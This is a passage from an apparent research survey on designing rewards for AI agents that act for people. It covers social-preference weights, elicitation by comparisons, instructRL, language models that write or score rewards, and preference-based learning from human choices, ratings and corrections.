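The study compared four ways to choose the weights: drawing them at random, asking a language model, training a small network to predict which weights score well, and dividing each weight's range into ten bands and using every band once. Each method produced ten sets of weights, and the agents trained on them voted on every move. They were tested with other trained agents whose weights were unknown. The band method and the prediction network scored 62 to 119 percent more than a voting team whose members all had the same weights. Random draws scored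 27 to 51 percent more, partly because they tend to bunch together and leave some preferences out.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored below that voting team in all three kitchens, but it was a single agent and the team had ten. It scored about the same as the baseline without voting, with 27 points to 21 in one kitchen and 14.8 to 15.0 in another. Powell and colleagues didn't test any agents with people, so their results don't conflict with the rankings from the sixty volunteers.

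### Giving other people's rewards a weight

Principals may also care about how other people fare. The simplest way to express this is the altruism weight, written w here:

r_i + w Σ r_j

where r_i is the agent's own reward and the sum runs over everyone else. At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 it counts everyone equally, which is the utilitarian rule.

In the two-household example, moving by ten hours costs a household an extra $50 and saves its neighbour $250. A proxy with altruism weight w moves if 250w is more than 50, which means w must exceed 0.2. If the neighbour's proxy is selfish, the altruistic household will pay the extra $50 every day. The proxy doesn't move at all at w = 0.19 but moves the full ten hours at w = 0.21, and a householder choosing w is unlikely to know whether it should be above or below 0.2.

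The altruism weight ignores who ends up ahead. *Inequity aversion*, a model from economics, takes this into account. With n players, its usual form is

r_i − (α/(n − 1)) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The α term penalizes being behind others (disadvantageous inequity) and resembles envy. The β term penalizes being ahead of them (advantageous inequity) and resembles guilt.

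This formula makes cooperation harder for the two households. If both keep their preferred times, neither penalty applies. A household that moves pays $300 more than its neighbour, so with α = 0.5 its $550 cost counts as $700. Both proxies therefore keep the preferred times, and both households pay the same high cost. If the formula compared two-day totals instead, it would not penalise taking turns, because each household would pay $800 over the two days.

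The two penalties also work differently in groups. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) covers games in which selfish actions bring immediate rewards but do harm later. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, which raised the whole group's reward. This benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty, and guilt helped only when enough agents had it.

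Envy worked even when only a few agents had it, because those agents immediately punished players who took too much. Envy was more effective when players could overuse a shared resource, while guilt was more effective when someone had to contribute to a common good. A principal who gives a proxy a high α (the weight on envy) may therefore get cooperation through punishment without having asked for anyone to be punished.

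Psychologists describe the same kind of preference as an angle, called *social value orientation*. If θ is the angle and r̄ is the average reward of the other parties, the agent maximises

r_i cos θ + r̄ sin θ

When θ is 0 degrees, only its own reward counts, and at 45 degrees its own reward and others' reward count equally. With one other party, θ is equivalent to the altruism weight w = tan θ, so the household moves once θ exceeds about 11 degrees.

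The angle can also serve as a target for how rewards are divided. The agent then loses reward in proportion to

|θ − arctan(r̄ / r_i)|

These two versions can rank the same results differently. At 45 degrees, the first values a result of 6 for the agent and 2 for its partner the same as a result of 4 each. The second penalises the 6–2 split because its angle is about 18 degrees. The statement "I care about my neighbour as much as myself" fits both versions.

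Some moral preferences are about conduct and don't depend on the other party's rewards. For example, a household may want its proxy always to return a favour. The designer can penalise the proxy for keeping its preferred time today if the neighbour moved yesterday. If the proxy considers only today's costs, any penalty above $50 will make it move. The penalty doesn't take the neighbour's savings into account, so the proxy would move even when the neighbour's machine was off and moving helped nobody.

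### Whether people choose the right numbers

Even experts often choose the wrong reward values when they know exactly what the agent should achieve. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts a small version of the hungry-and-thirsty animal task, where the aim was to keep the animal fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

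In 53 percent of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward was not the best policy for the task. The main reason was that experts rated how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being hungry and thirsty. The best situation gets the most points, but the reward favours an animal that stays at the water, keeps drinking and never eats. That animal earns about 0.8 points a step. If the food is six steps away and thirst returns about every ten steps, an animal that goes back and forth between food and water averages at most about 0.7.

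In 68 percent of cases, the experts also overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, so it worked less well with others. Booth and colleagues found the same problem in computer experiments with 5,196 reward functions. When they changed a setting such as the discount factor and ranked the rewards again, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. A principal who adjusts the weights until a proxy behaves well may therefore have to start again when the manufacturer updates the learning software.

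These experts were given a precise goal. A householder choosing weights for noise and fairness also has to work out the goal, and probably has less training.

### Help with choosing features and weights

Researchers have since automated much of the trial and error. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a language model writes the reward, and the system then trains an agent, evaluates it and revises the reward. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. Only four of 30 variations on the procedure clearly helped.

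Only two people, both researchers on the study, watched recordings for that evaluation and rated whether the agent had done the task and whether it had done it the way they expected. Their ratings agreed closely on the first question (correlation 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on the second (0.54). Nine of 67 simulated humanoids earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. People can apparently tell that something is missing from a weighted sum, even when they don't agree on what it is.

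*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts before any features have been chosen. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until the answers reach something basic. For a car journey, "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The designer then needs a measure for each basic objective, such as the trip's cost in dollars.

The next step removes redundant measurements. A variable can be dropped if the list already covers all its causes, and an algorithm finds the cheapest list that covers everything. This can lose information when the reward is a weighted sum. For example, a power bill is price multiplied by use, so if the list keeps price and use but drops the bill, no weighted sum of the two can reproduce it.

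The last step is to find the weights by asking the principal to compare imaginary outcomes. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the program picks questions that remove about half of the remaining range. Suppose a household values avoiding an hour's inconvenience at between $0 and $100. The program asks whether the household would pay $50 to avoid an hour's delay. A household whose true figure is $30 says no, then says yes when asked about $25. The range is now $25 to $50, which is enough to set the proxy's behaviour, because keeping the usual time is best at any figure above $25. Ten questions would narrow the range to about 10 cents. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

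In Shi and Knox's method, answers cannot contradict each other because every question concerns something the earlier answers left open, so the method cannot detect a mistake. If the household says yes to $50 by accident, all later questions will concern amounts between $50 and $100, and the method cannot recover the true figure. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it is unknown how often people would make such mistakes.

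*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a similar method, which is useful when trying out a bad policy would be dangerous. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of features and a plausible range for each. The program then generates pairs of outcomes within those ranges and collects preferences between them. For a pandemic policy, a pair might contrast fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown with more under a looser one. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

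The researchers scored each finished reward by how closely it ranked 500 real simulation runs in the same order as a known correct reward, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. In one insulin-dosing task, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. When a language model used the same description to answer the comparison questions instead, the resulting reward scored 0.85. The method also did better in most of the other tests, but worse on one of the traffic tasks.

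The answers to these questions all came from a language model or from a formula based on the correct reward, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can make sense of imaginary outcomes that may be physically impossible. The number of questions could also be a problem. The tests with formula-based answers used 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 with random errors, and at ten seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take a person nearly three hours.

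## Stating preferences in ordinary language

A principal could say what they want in a sentence or two, as people do with human teammates, instead of working through long lists of comparisons. A sentence contains no weights, so a program has to turn it into a reward. Researchers now use language models for this. The models can suggest actions that fit the sentence, score what the agent has done, or write the reward function as code.

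### How instructRL uses a sentence

In instructRL, the method that Hu and Sadigh published in 2023, the language model suggests actions. A person writes an instruction before training starts. At each step of the game, a simple program describes in words what the agent has just observed, and also describes each action the agent could take. The language model reads the instruction and the observation and gives each action a score ℓ(a) for how well it fits. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

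p_LLM(a) = exp(βℓ(a)) / Σ exp(βℓ(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger β makes the probabilities differ more. These probabilities aren't good enough to play the game, so reinforcement learning still trains the agent on the game's points while pulling its policy towards p_LLM.

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value Q(a). In instructRL, it picks the action with the highest

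Q(a) + λ log p_LLM(a)

The logarithm is zero for an action to which the language model assigns probability 1, and becomes more negative as the probability falls. The agent uses the same sum to predict its own next move when it updates its estimates, but the estimates count only game points.

Hu and Sadigh also built a version for PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of a policy π directly. This version penalises the policy in proportion to its KL divergence from p_LLM, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They mention that a designer could get a similar effect by changing the reward itself to

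r − λ log(π(a)/p_LLM(a))

The agent maximizes r + λ log p_LLM(a) − λ log π(a), where r is the task reward, p_LLM(a) is the probability the language model gives action a under the instruction, and π(a) is the agent's own probability of choosing it. The term λ log p_LLM(a) is an intrinsic reward for following the instruction, because it depends on how well the action fits the instruction and not on the score. The term −λ log π(a) is a bonus for acting unpredictably. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to p_LLM(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's value. If all actions have the same value, the agent follows the language model's probabilities. If one action's value exceeds the others' by many times λ, the agent almost always takes it, whatever the instruction.

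### One sentence in Say-Select

In Say-Select, Bob can't see the balls and Alice can only say numbers, so a scrambled code scores as well as one in which Bob selects the number Alice says. Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and set λ to 0.25. Their language model, GPT-J, received only Alice's latest number, while Bob's policy used her last two.

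Suppose Alice says "3" and the language model gives ball 3 a probability of 0.75 and each of the other five actions 0.05. Ball 3 then has an advantage of 0.25 × ln 15, or about 0.68 points. Both codes earn the same reward in the game itself, so this advantage is enough to draw Bob towards the natural code while he and Alice are still learning. It wouldn't be enough if they had already settled on a scrambled code, because Bob could lose 2 points by switching alone and getting a bad ball instead of a good one.

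If Alice repeats "3", the language model still favours ball 3 because it has no information that she is repeating herself. But the ball is now worth −1 and quitting is worth 0, so Bob is better off quitting. If λ were 0.5, the advantage would be 1.35 points and he would take the ball.

In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball Alice named and to quit when she repeated herself. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, so he learned that from the game's points. Alice had no instruction and learned to adapt to Bob.

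### Two conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give a limited number of hints to tell their partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep this card", but the reverse works equally well.

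Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. The language model, GPT-3.5, could not handle the full state of the game, so they gave it only the partner's last move. They asked it whether the agent should take each possible action, and scored a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. In the Q-learning version, a "yes" was worth 0.15 points more than a "no" at the start of training, compared with 1 point for a correctly played card. They halved λ at regular intervals, so by the end the difference was less than 0.01. The agents still kept the conventions, as expected when both conventions are equally good equilibria.

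Following an instruction barely lowered the agents' scores. Playing with copies of themselves, they averaged 23.78 points with the colour instruction and 23.92 with the number instruction, compared with 23.96 for ordinary Q-learning. Separately trained agents with the same instruction also played well together, probably in part because every agent began with an existing policy that used both kinds of hint and had no conventions of its own.

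### The trained policy and the person's knowledge of it

Ten people then each played with the ordinary Q-learning agent, with one of the instructed agents without seeing its instruction, and with the other after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

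The instructed policy alone brought no measurable gain. It scored 2 points lower than the ordinary one, with standard errors above 3 points on each average. Showing people the instruction added 10.9 points. A lost game scores 0, and without lost games the three averages work out at 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so people who had read the instruction did better mainly because they lost fewer games.

No participant played with the ordinary agent after reading a description of how it played, so some of the gain might come from having any accurate description of a partner. The ordinary agent's play would be harder to sum up in a sentence, though, because it used both kinds of hint to mark playable cards. Participants didn't choose the convention, so the experiment measures the value of a shared convention, not how well the agent satisfied anyone's preference. Unlike the principal who writes the instruction,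 a third party who deals with the proxy may not know what it was told to do.

### Instructions that change during the task

In instructRL, the instruction can't change once training begins, so a new instruction requires more training. When Hu and Sadigh instead added the language model's term to a Q-learning agent they had already trained, its scores with instructed partners rose by less than 0.2 points, and it played worse with copies of itself. The method also needs observations and actions that can be described in words, which is easy for "play my card at position A" but hard for the joint angles of a robot arm.

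Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to respond to instructions that arrive in the middle of a task. The obvious approach is to change the reward whenever an instruction arrives, but this has a side effect. If an instruction c arrives with probability q, the value of a state without one is

V(s, none) = E[r + γ(q V(s′, c) + (1 − q) V(s′, none))]

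Possible future instructions affect what an agent does now. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents lost points (50, for example) for using the left cutting board after someone had told them not to. They learned to avoid the board even when nobody had mentioned it, so they couldn't finish the dishes and averaged 3.6 points, compared with 152 for agents that never received instructions.

When the instruction changes from c to c′ during training, Lin and colleagues' correction replaces V(s′, c′) with V(s′, c), so the agent learns as if the earlier instruction had continued. With this correction, the team followed 99 percent of instructions and averaged 122 points when there were none. That score was a large improvement, but still about 20 percent below the score of the agents without instructions.

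Language has a smaller role here than in instructRL. Each type of instruction has its own reward function, and the agent's network learns which wordings belong to which type. The agent handled unfamiliar wordings such as "the delivery is mine" almost perfectly, but responded to "fly" and "spin around the room" with the same action. The instructions came from a simulator, not people.

*ICCO* (2025), a system for directing several robots with language, shows that following instructions can also directly harm task performance. When instructions conflicted with the task, robots using a comparison method followed them but largely failed to collect resources or stop invaders. ICCO's robots stopped the invaders but collected resources less effectively.

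### Language models that score behaviour

A language model can also evaluate the result after the agent has acted. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) introduced this method with GPT-3. The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's description or examples of what they want, and an account of what the agent did. The model then outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the behaviour fits what the user wants, which is converted to a reward of 1 or 0.

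One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The agent had to reject offers on behalf of simulated users, some of whom wanted at least 30 percent and others at least 60 percent. A single example with a short explanation was enough for GPT-3 to judge other offers accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32 percent.

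Kwon and colleagues also tested preferences about joint outcomes in four two-player games, including Battle of the Sexes. Agents always reached a suitable outcome when they were told to aim for equal rewards or the highest total. They did so in 75 percent of cases when they were told to aim for the best result for the worse-off player, or for an outcome where no player could do better without the other doing worse.

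In a pilot study, ten people each chose or invented a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "ambitious". Each person picked three recorded negotiations, marked whether each showed the style, and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the reversed answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56. The examples clearly steered the agent toward the chosen style, but an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, and the study did not include an agent trained without a style.

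This method uses the language model's answer as its only reward. Hu and Sadigh argue that this limits the method to short games, since the answer has to account for the rules and everything that has happened. InstructRL keeps the game's points in the reward, so the language model's answer has to account for much less.

When a scorer gives numbers instead of yes or no, adding them up can again make many small harms outweigh one grave harm. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate events from −10 to 10. Breaking a vase scored −3 and killing a person scored −10. An agent that has to choose between breaking ten vases and killing one person then gets a higher total by killing the person (−10 rather than −30). When Wang had GPT-3.5 compare whole routes instead, it chose the one that broke the vases, and the agent eventually stopped taking the route that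 killed the person.

Newer scorers use video, so not everything has to be described in words, but they miss anything the camera can't capture. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for simple manipulation, such as pressing buttons, but at only 0.36 for care tasks, where success depends on things like the force on a patient's arm. The researchers suspect that models judging from video have the same difficulty.

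### Language models that write the reward

Anyone who can program can read a reward written as code before an agent trains on it. In 2024, Eureka and Text2Reward established the usual cycle of writing a reward, training an agent on it and revising the reward. A language model writes the reward from the simulator's code and a description of the task, and its first drafts vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a Eureka run in which the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

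*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) applied this to pairs of cooperating agents in Overcooked. The language model wrote four reward programs in each of two rounds. Each program gave the two agents separate bonuses on top of the 20 points they shared for each soup. Between rounds, the model received reports on how the agents had behaved, including how evenly the bonuses were divided between them. The system kept the programs whose agents scored the most points from soup alone.

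| Kitchen | Soup points only | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room (little space) | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination (cooks must pass items) | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring (circular corridor) | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages (unequal access) | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest where the cooks depend on or easily block each other. In Forced Coordination, the later programs also divided the bonuses more evenly, which makes sense because a handover needs both cooks. However, the baseline is weak because its agents earned nothing until they delivered a soup, so the study doesn't show that the language model writes better rewards than a person who adds bonuses for the steps before delivery.

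The language model's instructions described the task, not anyone's preferences, and the agents never played with people. The search also selected rewards by soup points, so it would discard a reward that matched a principal's preferences if following them lowered the score. This could happen, for example, to a reward written for a cook who avoids onions.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz et al., 2026) addresses preferences about *how* an agent does a task. An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, so it may not express "deliver all the supplies of one kind before switching to another", which depends on what the agent delivered last. The paper's system writes one reward for choosing the next subtask based on the previous one, and another for how the agent carries out that subtask.

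One test of choosing subtasks used a version of Overcooked with a single cook, who had to chop salad ingredients in a given order. An ordinary reward can express this order, but only with intricate code that works out from coordinates what the cook is chopping. Among the rewards that still led to a finished salad, 93 percent of those for choosing subtasks produced the right order, compared with 10 percent of the ordinary ones. Online participants who watched videos from this kitchen rated how well the cook's behavior matched the instruction at 4.47 out of 5 with the subtask rewards and 1.70 with the ordinary ones.

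Some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but may instead pull itself along with its front legs, drag the others, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. In ROOT, a video model watches each trained robot and describes what looks wrong, and language models use the description to revise the code. Human raters preferred ROOT's results in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons with other methods, so its advantage ranged from almost none to moderate.

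### Instructions from real users

In most of these studies, the researchers wrote the instructions. Two exceptions are Kwon and colleagues' pilot and *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025). In the latter, 18 people described their own strategy for the board game Risk, then rated a system that followed the strategy, one that only tried to win, and one that worked against it. The study reports that the system was better aligned and easier to interpret when it used their stated intent. But the system planned its moves directly and did not learn from a reward, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an intrinsic reward would preserve what people meant. None of these studies had people write an instruction, train an agent on it and then play alongside that agent.

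Real instructions are likely to be less complete than the researchers' own. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window. They included every detail only 34 percent of the time.

### How a language model fills the gaps

When an instruction leaves something out, the language model fills the gap with an assumption. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how "the stock" is doing today without naming a company. A model may assume that the person means the S&P 500 index. GPT-4o still solved 33 percent of the underspecified requests in that study.

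If a language model wrongly guesses which situation a person has in mind, the error can end up in the reward. Wang asked GPT-3.5 and 15 people how appropriate it is to eat in public. GPT-3.5 based its answer on eating in a restaurant and gave a positive score, so the agent went for a hamburger. Some of the people were thinking of public transport, so an agent acting for one of them would have learned from a reward for a different situation.

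In instructRL, the game's score can correct some of the language model's errors. Hu and Sadigh tried a shorter Hanabi instruction that told the agent to play cards after a colour hint and "otherwise" to give a colour hint. GPT-3.5 answered 113 of 3,852 questions wrongly, and 109 of those errors came after number hints, which the shorter instruction doesn't mention. Agents trained on these answers still played almost exactly like the original agents. When paired with the original agents, they averaged 23.75 points, compared with 23.80 for pairs of original agents. The score can correct mistakes only when they lose points. If a householder asks for quiet "at night" and the model takes night to start at midnight instead of ten, a task reward based on the power bill won't correct the error.

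The assumptions a model makes about unstated requirements may also change without warning. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements and found that models often met those the instruction omitted, but not consistently. Performance on omitted requirements was also more likely to get worse after a model update than performance on stated ones. Listing every requirement in one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models had trouble following long instructions.

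Systems could ask the user instead, but they rarely do. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied AI agents that research a question and write up an answer. When the agents recognised that a request was incomplete, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Stating the assumption lets the user object, but in three of four conditions these answers lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap.

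There is little direct evidence on whether users notice a wrong assumption in a reward. The closest comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which asked people to choose reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 percent when they also saw an alignment score for each one. More than half the participants did no better than chance without the score. So even readable code may not be enough for users to spot a bad assumption.

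With InstructRL, a principal can also check the language model's answers to the Hanabi questions before training, since the model answers them all before training begins. With the shorter instruction, 113 answers were wrong, and a random sample of 100 answers would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Hu and Sadigh found these errors by comparing the answers with a rule they had written, but a principal would have to recognise a wrong answer by reading it.

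## Learning the reward from comparisons, ratings and corrections

A principal who can't spot a bad assumption in a written reward may still notice its effects when watching the agent. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* builds the reward from the principal's judgments of the agent's behaviour. The program shows the principal two short clips, and the principal picks the better one. After a batch of choices, the program fits a reward function that would explain them, trains the agent on it, and records new clips for the principal to compare. The reward function is usually a neural network that takes in the raw state and action, so nobody has to list any features. In Shi and Knox's method, a designer lists the features first, and the comparisons only narrow down their weights.

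### From choices to a reward

To connect rewards with choices, most researchers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If R_A and R_B are the rewards summed over clips A and B, then

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

With sums of 3 and 2, this is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same answer, because only the difference between them matters.

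The program uses a *loss* to measure how badly a reward fits the person's choices. The loss is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the clip the person picked. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. The program then adjusts the reward to lower the total loss. Each adjustment is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the clip the person didn't pick, so picking B moves the estimate 2.7 times as far as picking A. With a step size of 0.1, the difference between the clips grows from 1 to 1.05 if the person picks A, the more likely answer, but shrinks to 0.85 if they pick B.

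When there are few answers, one surprising answer can change the estimated reward a lot. If someone sees the same pair ten times and picks A nine times, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. One more vote for A raises it to 2.3, while one more vote for B lowers it to 1.5. If the person had picked A every time, the best-fitting difference would have no upper limit unless the designer capped the network's output. The formula estimates how strongly people prefer something from how often they contradict themselves, so consistent answers about a trivial difference can look like a strong preference.

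### When the judge is also a player

In most of this research, the person only watches the clips they judge, but in human-AI coordination they are often in the clip too and may have caused a bad result themselves.

In the two-choice game, both players score 10 for matching. Suppose the principal is the proxy's partner and would like both to play A, but plays B out of habit. In one clip, the proxy plays A, the principal plays B, and they score nothing. In another, both play B. The principal picks the second clip because it scored 10. If the reward network's only input is the proxy's action, it learns that B is better, the opposite of what the principal wants. A network that takes both actions as input can learn that mismatches are bad, but it can't learn that both playing A is best until a clip shows them doing so. Such clips become rarer as training steers the proxy towards B.

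People also change how they play as the proxy learns, so their earlier feedback may reflect a way of playing they have since dropped. For example, a cook who wanted the proxy to stay away from the left pot may be using the right one by the time the proxy has learned to avoid the left.

*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models this situation as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. Only the human knows the shared reward, which covers the task, the human's wishes about each player's part, and their preferences about how the team behaves. The AI receives no reward from the environment and has to learn the whole reward from the human's choices between clips, so there is no separate intrinsic reward and no weight λ for a designer to set.

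Two quantities describe how hard the game is for the AI. *Human flexibility* is the number of policies the human is willing to play. *Access to the human policy* is the share of training episodes in which the AI can observe what the human would do. In *Specified Orchestration*, the human has one fixed policy and the AI has full access to it. Bhambri and colleagues treat this case as a loose upper bound on performance.

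The driving tests use a three-lane road. The AI's car has to overtake the human's car and merge back in front of it, and the human wants the AI to pass in a particular lane. In the other tests, the human and the AI share control of one simulated body. In one of these, the human moves the right leg and the AI moves the left, so neither can make the body walk alone.

No people took part in the learning experiments. An agent trained to control everything by itself supplied the human's moves, and a script always picked the clip with the higher summed reward. The researchers wrote that reward for the driving tests and used the benchmark's reward for the other tests. The script made up to 800 comparisons in the driving tests and 1,400 in the shared-body tests.

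All three learning algorithms did best under Specified Orchestration. They did worse when the human player switched between three policies from one episode to the next, especially in a test where the players controlled the front and back of a running "cheetah". The AI did far worse in all four tests where it had no access to the human's actions. Having access for only part of training helped at first, but performance collapsed when access ended, which was halfway through training in the driving tests and a tenth of the way through in the cheetah test.

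The access results are partly due to the set-up. When the AI lacked access to the human, the program substituted random actions, so the AI learned to run with a partner whose joints moved at random. A model that imitates the human's play might do much better, but the researchers leave that for later work. Full access would be demanding for a real person, who would have to keep playing throughout training. The cheetah test ran for about a million steps, which would take about 28 hours at ten steps a second.

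A separate study of twenty people, based on Overcooked, compared adapting to a helper agent with following a fixed plan. Everyone finished with the plan, taking 46 seconds on average compared with 93 without it. When people had to adapt, only six took the bowl the helper passed them, and only two of those finished. All ten who fetched their own bowl finished. People also found the plan less frustrating. However, the interface highlighted each planned action in red, and following highlighted instructions is easier than making decisions, whatever the helper does. Nobody compared clips, so the study did not test whether an AI can learn a reward from a person who is also playing.

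### Ratings given during play

People can rate an agent while it acts, whereas comparing clips interrupts the game. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings from an earlier study in which 50 people watched an agent learn three games: bowling, finding treasure, and hide-and-seek. Each person rated the agent continuously from −1 to 1 for five or ten minutes per game. The earlier method, GUIDE, trained a network to predict these ratings and used its predictions as the reward.

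People gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen think people reward exploration early on and later expect results.

Because a person's ratings can shift over time, the program compares only ratings given within five seconds of each other. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. The program treats the higher-rated behaviour in each pair as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the range, which counts as a tie. It then fits a reward to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose someone gives exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.2 in the first minute, then −0.2 and −0.6 in the last. Standing still's first rating is higher than exploring's last, but exploring is rated higher within each minute.

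The agents trained on the learned rewards for another 15 or 50 minutes, depending on the game, with nobody watching. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the new method beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then had all 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips and trained a new reward on the share of votes. This version did best with both groups, and in two games it also beat a reward written by experts by hand.

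Voting helps when everyone wants the same thing, such as finding the treasure, because it averages out the raters' mistakes. But it would also average out real differences in preference. If 35 of 50 households wanted their appliances to run early, the combined reward would favour an early start for the other 15 too. A designer can therefore use votes to teach a proxy the task, but has to learn each principal's wishes from that principal.

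### Corrections

A low rating for a joint result doesn't show whose mistake it was. With a correction, the person picks one of the proxy's actions and says what the proxy should have done instead.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines corrections with a reward that describes the task only roughly. A person looks at 10 to 25 steps of play, picks a step and supplies a better action, or passes if nothing needs correcting. The method uses these corrections to adjust the agent's value estimates directly, rather than converting them into a reward. Its *margin loss* raises the estimated value of the corrected action until it exceeds every other action's value by a set amount. Training on the rough reward then carries the effect to earlier steps and guides the agent where nobody has corrected it.

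Most of the tests used simulated labellers. In the Atari game Boxing, the labeller averaged 66 points. An agent that combined the rough reward with 2,000 of the labeller's corrections reached 62, compared with 2 for an agent that used only the rough reward and 25 for the better of two agents that used only corrections. The combined method still performed well when random actions replaced up to a quarter of the corrections.

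In a small test with real people, the agents received fewer than 500 corrections per game. The rough reward for Seaquest, a submarine game, gave points for shooting fish but none for rescuing divers. With the corrections, the agent rescued 3.2 divers a game, compared with 2.1 for an agent that learned from the corrections alone. In a driving game, the rough reward only penalised crashes, and people were instructed to drive as fast as possible without crashing. The agent learned to drive close to the top speed but still crashed in 22 percent of runs, compared with 41 percent for the agent that learned from corrections alone.

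Jiang and colleagues also tried turning simulated labellers' corrections into a reward of −1 for every corrected step and 0 for every other step. The agent trained on this reward learned nothing, which they attribute to less than 1 percent of steps having corrections. This version left out the rough reward, so a penalty for corrected actions might still work when added to a task reward.

None of these games had a human partner. When there is one, whether a correction is useful also depends on what that person plans to do next. For example, "use the left pot" is good advice only while the person is using the right-hand pot.

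### Whether choices reveal summed reward

Bhambri and colleagues programmed their judge to compare summed rewards, but people may not judge that way. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would pick the first clip.

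*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposed that people judge clips by *regret*, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. The steps towards the goal in the first clip have no regret. Each step away from the goal in the second clip has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the extra distance. The totals are 0 and 4. Less regret is better, so these enter the Bradley-Terry formula as 0 and −4, which gives a 98 percent chance of picking the first clip. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better performance.

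Summed reward remains common because it is simpler to use than regret, which requires the program to recompute the best behaviour each time its estimate of the reward changes. Researchers could instead try to make people's answers fit the formula, which is the subject of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then learns the negative of each action's regret and uses it as a reward. For a single agent, a perfect estimate would still favour the best behaviour, because the best action has zero regret and every other action has more.

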